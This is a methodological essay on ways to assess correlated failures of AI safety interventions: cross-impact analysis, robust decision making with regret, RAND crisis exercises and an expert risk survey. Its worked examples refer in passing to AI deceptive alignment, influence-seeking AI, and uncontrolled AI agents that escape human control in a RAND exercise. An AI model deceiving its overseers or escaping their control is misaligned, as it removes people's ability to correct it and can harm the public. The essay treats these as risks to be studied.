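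Whether making jumps rarer also reduces deception depends on why the two coincide. If jumps cause deception, making them rarer lowers the overall probability of deception from 0.40 to about 0.34. If a new training method causes both, limits on computing power might prevent most jumps but leave deception at 0.40. The correlation and the original joint failure probability are the same in both cases, so testing a policy requires a causal claim that calculating joint failure does not.

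### Cross-impact balances

Probabilities for events like early deceptive alignment are hard to defend, and one branch of cross-impact analysis, called cross-impact balances, does not use them. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart introduced it in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) presents it as a way to analyse systems qualitatively without complex mathematics. The Cascade Institute, which uses the method, says in its short guide *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* that the aim is to find possible stable futures for systems with many interdependent variables.

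The analyst chooses several factors and lists the possible states of each. Experts then rate how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. A scenario consists of one state for each factor. To test it, the analyst adds up the influence of its states on each possible state of every factor. The scenario is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total than the chosen one.

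In the jump and deception example, an expert might say that a jump promotes deception (+1) and hinders its absence (−1), that having no jump does the reverse, and that deception doesn't affect whether there is a jump. Of the four combinations, only the one with both conditions and the one with neither are then consistent. The other two fail the test because deception has the higher total when there is a jump, and its absence has the higher total when there isn't.

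These scores express the same direction of influence as the earlier probabilities, but the method rejects two combinations with a total probability of 0.34. One of them, deception without a jump, has a probability of 0.22 and is more likely than deception with a jump, which the method keeps. A scenario's consistency therefore doesn't show whether it is probable enough to matter.

Using only the consistent scenarios as columns would also distort the correlation between interventions. A and B both work in one of the two remaining columns and both fail in the other, so their scores would correlate at +1 and they would look like a cluster, although their failures actually correlate at +0.27. An intervention that fails only when deception arises without a jump would appear never to fail, because the matrix would have no column for that scenario.

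### The case against leaving out probabilities

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) argue in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* that non-probabilistic variants of the method are problematic when safety is at stake. To calculate the overall probability of harm, an analyst multiplies each scenario's probability by the chance of harm if it occurs, then adds the results. Leaving scenarios out makes the total too low unless the analyst raises the estimates for the others to compensate. But regulators in fields such as nuclear safety often require an estimate that may exceed the real risk but does not fall below it.

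Cross-impact balances can rule out nearly every scenario. In one of Weimer-Jehle's examples, which has five factors, only three of the 324 possible scenarios are consistent. Salo and colleagues construct two small sets of ratings for which no scenario is consistent. In one set, the ratings rise or fall steadily as a factor moves from low to high, so the result doesn't depend on an erratic pattern of answers. They accept that the ratings may be the cause, but point out that the method gives experts no structured guidance on avoiding such results.

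They instead ask experts how many times more likely one outcome becomes if another occurs. For deception and a jump, the answer is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The ratio is the same in both directions, so experts answer once per pair instead of twice and can't give the contradictory answers in Gordon's chemical example. They can also give a range instead of a single number. Before each new judgement, the analyst calculates which values would be compatible with the earlier ones.

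An optimisation program then finds the highest and lowest risk among all the probability distributions that satisfy these judgements. In the running example, if the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.8 and the two initial probabilities are exact, the joint failure probability is between 0.14 and 0.22. If the probability of a jump is only known to be between 0.2 and 0.4 and that of deception between 0.3 and 0.5, the range widens to between 0.07 and 0.36. Salo and colleagues would call a system safe if the upper bound is below the highest tolerable risk, and unsafe if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, they would collect more information. If the highest tolerable risk is 0.10, the wider range justifies neither verdict.

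Salo and colleagues try the method on a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, using nine factors with 1,152 combinations. They calculate risk as the probability that the radiation dose to people exceeds a threshold. They stress that the figures are illustrative and do not measure the repository's actual safety.

| Information included | Upper bound on the risk |
| - | - |
| Probabilities of the individual factors | 0.576 |
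| Ranges for the influences between linked factors | 0.571 |
| Near-independence among the six factors that no other factor influences | 0.427 |

Most of the reduction comes from the last step, in which the analysts state that these six factors hardly affect one another. This method keeps the risk estimate high until someone is willing to defend the claim of independence, whereas an ordinary calculation would assume independence wherever nobody had mentioned a connection. AI safety matrices would benefit from the same requirement, since their low estimates of joint failure often assume independence without saying so.

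### What defenders can answer

One reply is that cross-impact balances have a different purpose. On its *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page, ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart group that develops the method, lists planning, strategy development and intervention analysis as uses for consistent scenarios. Someone who wants to understand how a few futures might hold together does not need a total probability. Even an empty result can be informative, because it suggests either that the experts' judgements conflict or that no combination of states would be stable. Salo and colleagues themselves think leaving out scenarios matters less when the stakes are low or the aim is mainly to learn.

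Defenders can also say that experts know whether a jump would promote deception but have no basis for a figure such as 0.6. This is a fair objection to precise probabilities, but it is weaker against Salo and colleagues' version, in which an expert who knows only the direction of an influence can say that the ratio is above 1. The resulting range may be too wide to be useful, but it shows the decision-maker how little the experts know.

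The probabilistic method is also laborious, because it needs an estimate of the harm in every scenario, and ten factors with five states each produce nearly ten million scenarios. Salo and colleagues suggest making these estimates with computer models, or simplifying them by using only two or three main factors. The Dessel study could use existing models of the repository. For AI catastrophes, people would have to make most of the estimates by judgement, so a method that reduces millions of scenarios to a handful is attractive.

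Salo and colleagues concede that a non-probabilistic study need not underestimate risk if analysts deliberately include dangerous scenarios and allow for those they leave out. They still object that nobody can formally check whether the analysts have included enough. This objection is decisive if the goal is to calculate how often interventions fail together, but it matters less if analysts use cross-impact balances only to find candidate columns for a matrix and then restore any rejected combination in which several interventions would fail.

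### The proposal for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, review ten techniques from other industries that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could use to assess catastrophic risks. They "strongly recommend" three and "recommend" four. Cross-impact analysis is among the three they only "encourage", mainly because it is complicated and can take several months.

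Their main example concerns competition. A company would list events such as rivals releasing new models, existing AI companies raising money and new ones starting up. Experts would estimate how each event affects the others, and the company could then test how releasing its own model would affect them all. This is Gordon's policy test with a release decision as the policy. The company could test a safety measure the same way, for example by comparing an immediate release with a delayed one.

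Koessler and Schuett advise companies to begin with their own experts and existing software, to use cross-impact analysis before important decisions such as deployment, and to ask for probabilities instead of ratings on a scale. They found theoretical arguments that it should be accurate but no empirical studies. Gordon admitted in 1994 that nobody had shown that people judge conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones.

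They also warn that the simulations in most cross-impact software focus on the most likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophic ones. Probabilistic methods can therefore have a fault similar to the one Salo and colleagues find in cross-impact balances. Salo and colleagues avoid it by searching for the highest possible risk instead of sampling typical futures, so their method is better suited to rare but disastrous joint failures.

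### A survey that combined 14 dimensions of AI's future

Koessler and Schuett cite one application of cross-impact analysis to AI, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022). But Kilian, Ventura and Bailey call their method general morphological analysis, which divides a problem into dimensions, lists the possible conditions of each and examines the combinations. Analysts normally rule out pairs of conditions that contradict each other, which leaves a smaller set of coherent futures.

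Kilian and colleagues used 14 dimensions, including the speed of AI progress, competition between countries and the strength of international governance. They count 47 conditions, although their results list 46, and calculate that these can combine in 15,116,544 ways. They approached AI researchers, risk analysts and people from existential-risk forums and conferences, and received 79 completed surveys on how likely the conditions were and 42 on their impact on society and security. Respondents found the impact questions harder, which may explain why fewer people completed that survey.

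On a scale from 0 to 1, the conditions with the highest impact ratings were a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap to superintelligence (0.88), an AI arms race (0.86) and influence-seeking by AI systems (0.84). Respondents thought influence-seeking fairly likely, at 0.65, but gave a fast takeoff only 0.45. The most likely date for AI that can do most human cognitive tasks was 20 to 40 years away. Kilian and colleagues then grouped the results into four futures:

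- "Balancing Act": slow progress, with AI widely available and countries turning inward.
- "Accelerating Change": moderate progress, with a few large companies gaining power over governments.
- "Shadow Intelligent Networks": advanced abilities that emerge from many interacting systems.
- "Emergence": a fast takeoff in a non-Western country during an arms race.

The survey lacks the judgements a cross-impact analysis needs. Some participants objected that certain dimensions depended on others, and Kilian and colleagues told them to rate each condition independently. Nobody estimated how an arms race would change the probability of a fast takeoff. The value for each pair of conditions is the average of their separate ratings.

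The average of several conditions' likelihood ratings can't serve as the probability that they all hold. Human-level AI is rated 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so averaging gives the pair 0.53. But a pair can't be more likely than its less likely member, which would limit this one to 0.51, and if the two were independent, the probability would be about 0.28. The ratings aren't strictly probabilities anyway, because those for the three mutually exclusive arrival dates add up to 1.51.

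Averaging also determines what we could learn about interventions from the data. Kilian and colleagues treat governance and technical safety as conditions, so respondents rated them without reference to any particular scenario. Strong international governance has an impact rating of 0.15 and weak governance 0.73, with higher ratings meaning greater disruption. The next table averages these ratings with those for two speeds of progress.

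| Governance | Slow takeoff (0.20) | Fast takeoff (0.88) |
| - | - | - |
| Strong (0.15) | 0.175 | 0.515 |
| Weak (0.73) | 0.465 | 0.805 |

Strong governance improves the result by 0.29 in both columns, and would in any other column. Averaging therefore cannot represent governance that works well in a slow takeoff and fails in a fast one. If someone used the other safety and governance conditions as rows, every pair of rows would have a score correlation of exactly +1, and the arithmetic would produce this perfect cluster whatever the experts believed.

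The four futures are also partly a product of the method. The clustering program groups pairs with similar ratings, and the analyst chooses the number of groups. Kilian and colleagues explain that the program separated the values from lowest to highest. A fast takeoff and an arms race can end up in the same future because both have high impact ratings, even without evidence that one makes the other more likely. Kilian and colleagues say they are exploring what is plausible rather than predicting, and the futures may still be useful for planning, but they don't show which dangers would occur together.

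Koessler and Schuett propose a method but do not carry it out, and Kilian and colleagues rate possible features of the future. Neither publication scores safety measures under different scenarios.

### Adding dependence to an existing table

Dung and Mai's table could supply the missing scores. Experts would only need to estimate the probability of each of the seven conditions and one ratio for each of the 21 pairs. These estimates would bound the probabilities of all 128 combinations of conditions. The crosses in the table would then show which techniques are threatened in each combination.

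The ratio for the safety tax and dangerous generalisation deserves attention first because between them these conditions affect every technique in the table. Suppose developers refuse to pay the tax with probability 0.5 and models generalise dangerously with probability 0.4. The two conditions coincide with probability 0.2 if they are independent, and with probability 0.3 if each makes the other 1.5 times as likely. The second figure could be closer to the truth if intense competition discourages spending on safety and leads companies to rush training. In that case, measures that reduce competition would make both conditions less likely, although they wouldn't remove any crosses from the table.

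## Robust decision making: comparing strategies by regret across many futures

Turning Dung and Mai's table into probabilities of joint failure would take at least 28 estimates, and experts may never agree on them. Robust decision making (RDM) lets analysts compare strategies without that agreement. They run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions under which it does badly, and revise it so that it does badly less often.

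RDM grew out of an argument at RAND, an American research organisation, about computer models of combat. After Argentina landed troops on the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war during the British task force's two-month voyage there. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. RDM's developers later argued that the sceptics had asked the wrong question, because a model can help a government decide which forces to send without predicting the war.

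### A water plan and 200 futures

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a completed study for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. In its 2005 plan, the agency aimed to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but did not account for climate change. RAND helped the agency test the plan in 2007.

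In the first step, framing the decision, the people involved agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. For the water plan, the analysts varied six uncertain quantities, covering such things as the future climate, the cost of imported water and whether the agency would meet its own targets. The agency counted the plan as failing in any future where its cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate.

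The analysts then used a computer model to test the plan in 200 futures, each with its own values for the uncertain quantities. The plan failed in 120 of them.

The next step is scenario discovery, a search for what the failures have in common. One widely used program starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims away a thin slice containing few failures, until most of the remaining futures are failures. This describes the dangerous region with limits on only a few quantities. The water plan had high costs in futures where rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of it reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Without all three, the plan did reasonably well.

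Finally, the analysts revise the strategy and test it again. RAND compared the plan with six alternatives. One kept the same near-term measures but had the agency check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown too large, and respond if it had. This change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years. That version failed in 25 futures. A plan with every near-term improvement would have removed almost all the failures, but it was harder to carry out.

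Scenario discovery reverses the usual order of building a matrix. Dung and Mai chose their columns before scoring the techniques, whereas RAND's analysts derived the important conditions from the futures in which the plan failed. RAND's approach is less likely to combine conditions that affect strategies differently in one broad column, as Dung and Mai did with capability.

Because analysts keep the results of every run, they can also count how often two strategies fail in the same future. But the analysts chose the futures to cover a wide range of assumptions, not to match how likely they were, so these counts aren't probabilities. The plan's 120 failures, for example, don't mean it had a 60% chance of failing.

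### Regret

The water agency judged its plans against a fixed cost limit. When results vary greatly between futures, RDM analysts often use regret instead, which is the gap between a strategy's result in a future and the best result any strategy achieves there:

regret of a strategy in future s = best score in s − the strategy's score in s

RAND used regret in an early study of climate policy with four strategies: no action, a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, and a tax and subsidy together. It ran them through 1,611 futures that differed in 30 uncertain quantities. The two strategies with a tax consistently did better than the others. The tax alone was best if climate damage was low and new technology spread easily, and the combination was best otherwise. RAND considered the combination more robust because it had little regret in the futures where the tax alone was better,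 while the tax alone had a lot of regret in the rest.

Comparing strategies by regret can hide the futures in which they all fail. If every strategy scores zero in some future, they all have zero regret there, so that future has no effect on which strategy looks best. Analysts therefore also need to look at the scores themselves and consider strategies not yet on the list.

### Three strategies and a mixture

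In the next example, strategy A might be a race to build powerful AI first, B moderate regulation, and C a pause. The futures might be worlds in which alignment is easy, moderately hard and very hard. The scores are invented, and higher scores are better.

| Strategy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Average | Lowest score | Maximum regret |
| - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
| A | 90 | 60 | 10 | 53.3 | 10 | 70 |
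| B | 50 | 55 | 50 | 51.7 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50.0 | 20 | 70 |
| Half A, half C | 55 | 55 | 45 | 51.7 | 45 | 35 |

The best scores in the three futures are 90, 60 and 80. A's regrets are therefore 0, 0 and 70, B's are 40, 5 and 30, and C's are 70, 10 and 0. B looks the most robust of the three because it has the lowest maximum regret, while A and C are tied for last. But an even mixture of A and C has a maximum regret of 35, which is lower than B's, because each does well where the other does badly. Their scores have a correlation of about −0.99. Ranking the strategies individually would miss this mixture because it would eliminate both A and C.

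A strong negative correlation doesn't guarantee the best mixture, though. Seven parts B to one part A scores 55, 55.6 and 45, slightly better than the equal mixture of A and C, although the scores of A and B have a correlation of +0.14. Each strategy's scores in the first and third futures add up to 100, and the best scores there add up to 170. The two regrets therefore always add up to 70, so no mixture can have a maximum regret below 35. Calculating how a wide range of mixtures performs in every future is safer than picking the pair with the most negative correlation.

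The choice also depends on what people mean by robust. Someone who wants the highest guaranteed score should choose B, which never falls below 50. Someone who thinks the three futures are equally likely and wants the highest average should choose A.

### Whether racing and pausing can be mixed

The calculation assumes that half of A and half of C produce the average of their scores. This may be roughly true for a foundation that splits its money between two research projects, but a country in Barnett and Scher's scenarios has to choose between racing and pausing. If it races with less than full effort it may lose, and if it allows many exceptions to a pause, the pause may not hold. The even mixture's maximum regret is 5 points below B's, so if combining A and C lowers the score by more than 5 points in every future, B is the better choice.

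Tossing a coin between A and C doesn't help much either. The average scores are again 55, 55 and 45, but the country ends up with all of A or all of C, so its regret could still be 70. Having one country race while another pauses isn't a mixture in this sense, because the first country's race may undo what the second country's pause achieves.

People choosing a response in a simulated crisis face the same difficulty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president after a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. If China was responsible, they wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so they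 asked for a better way to identify the attacker.

This is an argument for an adaptive strategy, in which a government prepares for both cases and commits when it knows more. Suppose waiting loses 10 points in every future, and the government then picks the better of A and C 80% of the time. Its average regret in the first and third futures is 0.2 × 70 + 10 = 24, which is lower than the even mixture's 35. If it is right only 60% of the time, its average regret is 38, and the mixture would be better if it were possible. At either accuracy, a wrong choice leaves a regret of 80.

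An adaptive strategy therefore needs good signposts, which are observable signs that it is time to change course. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (the 2026 review) suggests two for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The signposts are AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. These would show that AGI may be closer than planners assumed. But to choose between A and C, a government would need to know whether alignment is easy or hard, which these signposts would not show.

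### Proposals to use the method for AI

Max Reddel has made the most detailed case for using these methods in AI governance. His introductory post, *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, is based on a 2022 talk and explains the general approach to policy researchers. He later outlined a model for AI governance in which governments, companies, civil society groups and individual users follow their own rules and react to one another. Analysts would use it to find futures in which the system does badly, have a program search for combinations of policies that do well in those futures, and retest those combinations in tens of thousands of others.

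Reddel expects this to produce a set of options for governments to choose from, not a single best policy. The program would keep each combination that no other can beat on one goal without doing worse on another. He sketches two applications, fairness between demographic groups and existential risk, but calls them very rough and preliminary. He reports no scores for any policy.

A more recent proposal calls for open-source software, or a consultancy, to help AI policy organisations test their plans. Its example is a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. It is uncertain whether the chip factories would survive, whether the United States would have stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government would agree to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. A few hand-written scenarios can't cover all the combinations. According to the proposal, no one was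 known to be doing this kind of modelling for AI governance.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM to governments deciding which emergency capabilities to build. It suggests favouring capabilities that are valuable in many futures, along with cheap protection against the most severe ones. It warns that governments otherwise tend to prepare for whichever risk is getting attention.

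Nobody appears to have published results from a working RDM model of AI safety strategies, so the only regret figures for a race or a pause are invented ones. The lack of historical data is a major obstacle. In the climate study, RAND kept only futures in which its model reproduced 50 years of economic growth and changes in energy technology. There is no similar record of AI takeovers or international pauses that could rule out bad models.

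### A small version using Dung and Mai's table

An analyst could still try part of the method on Dung and Mai's table by treating the 128 combinations of its conditions as futures. Suppose a technique fails if any condition with a cross in its row holds, and a portfolio succeeds if at least one of its techniques does. The table below counts the futures in which each portfolio succeeds, first with every question mark read as a tick, then with every one read as a cross.

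| Portfolio | Question marks read as ticks | Question marks read as crosses |
| - | - | - |
| RLHF | 4 | 4 |
| Representation engineering | 32 | 32 |
| Iterated amplification | 32 | 32 |
| Scientist AI | 64 | 16 |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 80 | 44 |
| Representation engineering and iterated amplification | 48 | 48 |
| All seven techniques | 81 | 56 |

Under the generous reading, representation engineering and Scientist AI succeed in 80 futures, and the other five techniques together add only one. Under the strict reading, the best pair is representation engineering and iterated amplification. The first pair has a regret of at most 4 futures compared with the best pair under either reading, whereas the second pair's regret could be 32. A funder who can support only two techniques and doesn't know how to read the question marks therefore has a reason to choose representation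 engineering and Scientist AI.

Using all seven techniques together still fails in 47 of the 128 futures under the generous reading. In all 47, developers refuse to accept the safety tax, which rules out Scientist AI and iterated amplification. Comparing regret would not reveal these failures, because no portfolio in the table does better in those futures.

These counts inherit the weaknesses of the table. They also treat all 128 combinations alike, although some must be much more likely than others.

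### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has also used role-played crises to study how governments might prepare for AGI. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of these "Day After" simulations. Rich Girven describes their goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RDM has the same goal, but the exercises have no computer model that calculates what each response would achieve.

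A typical exercise lasts two hours and has ten to 16 participants. In the published exercises, most groups play senior officials who advise the president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future and develops over two turns. RAND's analysts then review the notes to identify the main questions participants faced, the capabilities they wanted and the response plans, or "playbooks", they wished they had.

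Smith and colleagues' cyberattack exercise, called Robot Insurgency, ran four times in 2025. In the first turn, participants learn that hijacked vehicles, drones and other machines have killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading around the world. The four groups had 50 participants: 33 analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 current or former officials.

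Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within a year. Then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

| Measure | Robot Insurgency | Two Moonshots |
| - | - | - |
| Government expertise in AI | To analyse the rogue agents and trace where they came from | To check claims about progress in China and at the American company |
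| Cooperation with AI companies | To gain technical help during the attack | To create a framework for collaboration as AI becomes more powerful |
| Relations with China | A back channel for dealing with a rogue AI, which participants in all four runs wanted | An understanding with China for some participants, and faster competition for others |

The first two measures recur fairly clearly. The third recurs only as a subject of discussion, since some participants in Two Moonshots wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who emphasised the danger to humanity were more willing to give up some advantage for an agreement with China. Other measures depended on the crisis. Participants asked for backup systems and ways to shut down machines in response to the cyberattack, and discussed investment, energy regulation and access to government data in response to the race with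 China.

Even recurring measures may require different things in different crises. In Robot Insurgency, the government needs AI companies to share expertise it doesn't have. In Two Moonshots, it has to judge a company's claim while that company is asking for help. A government that relied on AI companies for technical advice might be well prepared for the first crisis but badly prepared for the second.

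*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs, with 119 participants, of a later RAND exercise about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The exercise widens the range of threats in the series, but the format and several of the authors are still the same.

### Five problems that can pull against each other

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND suggested five problems that could serve as columns for comparing national strategies: a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives one country a decisive military advantage, gradual but fundamental shifts in power, non-experts who become able to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities that act on their own, and instability between countries. Mitre and Predd warn that progress on one problem can undermine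 progress on another.

In Two Moonshots, for example, participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took options that would speed up American development more seriously. Such options might help with the wonder-weapon problem but worsen instability, because they could make relations with China less stable. The scores would have to allow for negative effects, as they would for alignment techniques that do harm in some worlds.

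The five problems can also occur together. For example, a race for a wonder weapon is a source of instability. The problems are therefore more useful as a checklist for judging a strategy in each future than as alternative futures.

### Why recurring measures are weak evidence of robustness

Participants asked for government expertise in AI in both crises, but this is weak evidence that such expertise is robust. In both exercises, people play officials who face an emergency they don't understand, and are asked what they need. They would probably ask for better information and coordination in nearly any crisis written this way. RAND's staff also wrote the scenarios, invited the participants and interpreted the notes, which included identifying capabilities that participants had only implied.

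As an invented example, suppose a useful measure has a 90% chance of coming up in an exercise. If the format is so suggestive that a useless measure has an 80% chance, seeing the measure in two exercises multiplies the odds that it is useful by (0.9 ÷ 0.8)², or about 1.3. If a useless measure had only a 20% chance, the same result would multiply the odds by about 20. Both figures assume that the two exercises are independent. Because they share authors and a format, the second probably adds less.

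The more basic problem is that people in the AGI exercises kept asking for certain measures, but their requests didn't test whether those measures would work. By contrast, RAND's study of water management in the Colorado River basin used a computer to find the best set of actions for each of many futures, then picked out the actions that appeared in most of those sets. An action that recurred in that study had performed well in the model across most of the futures.

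The same is true of the "no-regret" responses in Robot Insurgency. Participants identified some steps they would take whoever was behind the attack, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps may well be sensible, but nobody measured their regret, which would have required comparing them with the best use of the same money and time. Isolating a data centre that turned out to be safe, for instance, could do a lot of economic damage.

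A measure that recurs in every crisis can also be a shared point of failure. If the responses to a cyberattack, a pandemic and a foreign AGI project all depend on one small team of government experts, a mistake by that team could undermine all three. RAND plans to look for patterns across its scenarios and to rerun some exercises with new capabilities already in place, such as rapid attribution of an attack. The reruns would be better evidence than the patterns, because participants might still be unable to cope. Exercises written by a different organisation, with its own idea of what an AI crisis looks like, would also help.

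### The choice of model and futures

One objection to RDM is that its results depend on which futures analysts include. In the three-strategy example, A has zero regret in the first two futures, and C has a maximum regret of 10 in the last two. Supporters of A could therefore make it look the most robust by rejecting the third future as implausible, and supporters of C could do the same by rejecting the first.

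The ranking also depends on which strategies are compared. Suppose someone adds D, which scores 0, 0 and 100. D is a poor choice, with a maximum regret of 90, but it raises the best score in the third future from 80 to 100. This increases B's maximum regret to 50 and that of the even mixture of A and C to 55, so B now ranks above the mixture even though the scores of both are unchanged.

RDM's defenders answer that analysts should report the conditions under which each strategy is best, instead of naming one as the best overall. In the example, A has a higher expected score than B whenever the first future is at least as likely as the third. People who disagree about the probabilities can then see which disagreement affects the choice of strategy.

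Lempert and colleagues describe a case where comparing strategies across many futures changed the answer. In 2007, Congress was considering whether to renew a federal programme that supported terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that without it, Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption from no compensation to full compensation, along with 16 other uncertain quantities. It found that the programme would save taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions, and at almost any level of compensation above zero.

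Analysts can also search for futures that contradict their conclusions. In the climate study, a program searched combinations of values that RAND had not yet examined and found no plausible counterexample. This check is useful, but it only changes the numbers inside a model, so it can't discover a mechanism that the model leaves out. With AI, people often disagree about the mechanism itself. Reddel, for example, warns against building on standard economic models that assume markets in equilibrium and people with perfect foresight, because a rapid AI takeoff might violate both assumptions. Testing strategies in several models built by people who disagree would be more convincing.

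Others object to minimising the maximum regret because it lets a single bad future determine the choice of strategy, however unlikely that future is. This can mean giving up large gains in other futures. Excluding the least plausible futures reduces the problem, but someone has to choose the cutoff. RDM analysts often prefer a strategy whose regret stays below some limit in as many futures as possible. For AI safety, this can give too little weight to rare catastrophes, since a strategy could do well in 95% of the futures and lead to human extinction in the rest. Ruling out such a strategy would require a separate limit on catastrophic outcomes.

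The proposal for an AI policy consultancy acknowledges that sharing a model creates a further risk. Organisations that plan separately tend to make different mistakes, so some may happen to be ready for a shock that surprises the others. If they all test their plans on versions of one model, each may become more robust to the futures in that model, but a danger missing from it is more likely to catch all of them unprepared.

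## Expert surveys that rate risks and measures

In Dung and Mai's table, two people set every score. A survey can draw on dozens or hundreds of experts and show how much they disagree. Kilian and colleagues' respondents rated features of the future, while other researchers have asked experts about particular risks or safety measures. A matrix needs both together, with a rating of each measure under each scenario.

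### The MIT survey of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

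Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at companies building the most advanced AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.

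Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, which gives the wording of the question, experts had to choose the highest level if several kinds of harm were possible. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, so a 20% rating for catastrophic harm does not mean a 20% chance of a million deaths.

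### How much mitigation lowered the ratings

Experts answered the question twice, once for each of two scenarios. In "Business as Usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed at AI. In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. Saeri and colleagues kept this description short because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have anchored the answers, but they accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

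The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

| Risk | Business as Usual | Pragmatic Mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
| - | - | - | - |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 47% |
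| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (a race between companies or countries) fell the most, by about 10 percentage points each. Power centralisation fell least of the five. It stayed above 10%, as did dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

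Saeri and colleagues warn that a high risk has more room to fall, so a large drop does not necessarily mean that experts think the risk is easy to reduce. Comparing proportional drops partly corrects for this, and the drop for competitive dynamics then stands out. The scenario's wording may explain this result. If organisations and governments are all making an effort to address AI risks, competition has not stopped them, so the scenario partly assumes that the race is under control.

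The ratings of average harm are less informative. They fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These drops are so similar that experts may have lowered each rating by about the same amount simply because the question mentioned mitigation.

Experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record. On misalignment, some considered harm implausible because current AI has no goals of its own, while others thought harm was unlikely but could become catastrophic very quickly. Experts also had different priorities. When all 272 chose up to three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

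### One bundle of mitigations is only one row

The 24 risks would be the columns of a matrix, since each is a kind of threat. The two "scenarios" differ only in whether the intervention happens, so comparing them gives the scores for a single row, the bundle of pragmatic mitigations. This row shows which risks experts expect the bundle to reduce, but calculating a correlation between measures requires at least two rows.

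The experts could give the same answers about the bundle whether the measures inside it are positively or negatively correlated. Suppose it contains measures X and Y, whose effects add up, and it lowers one risk by 10 points and another by 6. If X and Y each lower the first risk by 5 and the second by 3, their scores have a correlation of +1. If X lowers the risks by 8 and 1, and Y lowers them by 2 and 5, the correlation is −1.

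Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work. They suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and feasible each measure is. Experts in that study would have to rate each measure's effect on each risk to show which measures share weaknesses.

The survey paper describes one way that protections could fail together. Experts assigned most responsibility for managing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to those who make and enforce the rules. A race puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and tempts them to lobby for weaker rules, so developers' caution and the rules could both weaken at once. This is an argument about incentives, and the survey did not measure how likely this outcome is.

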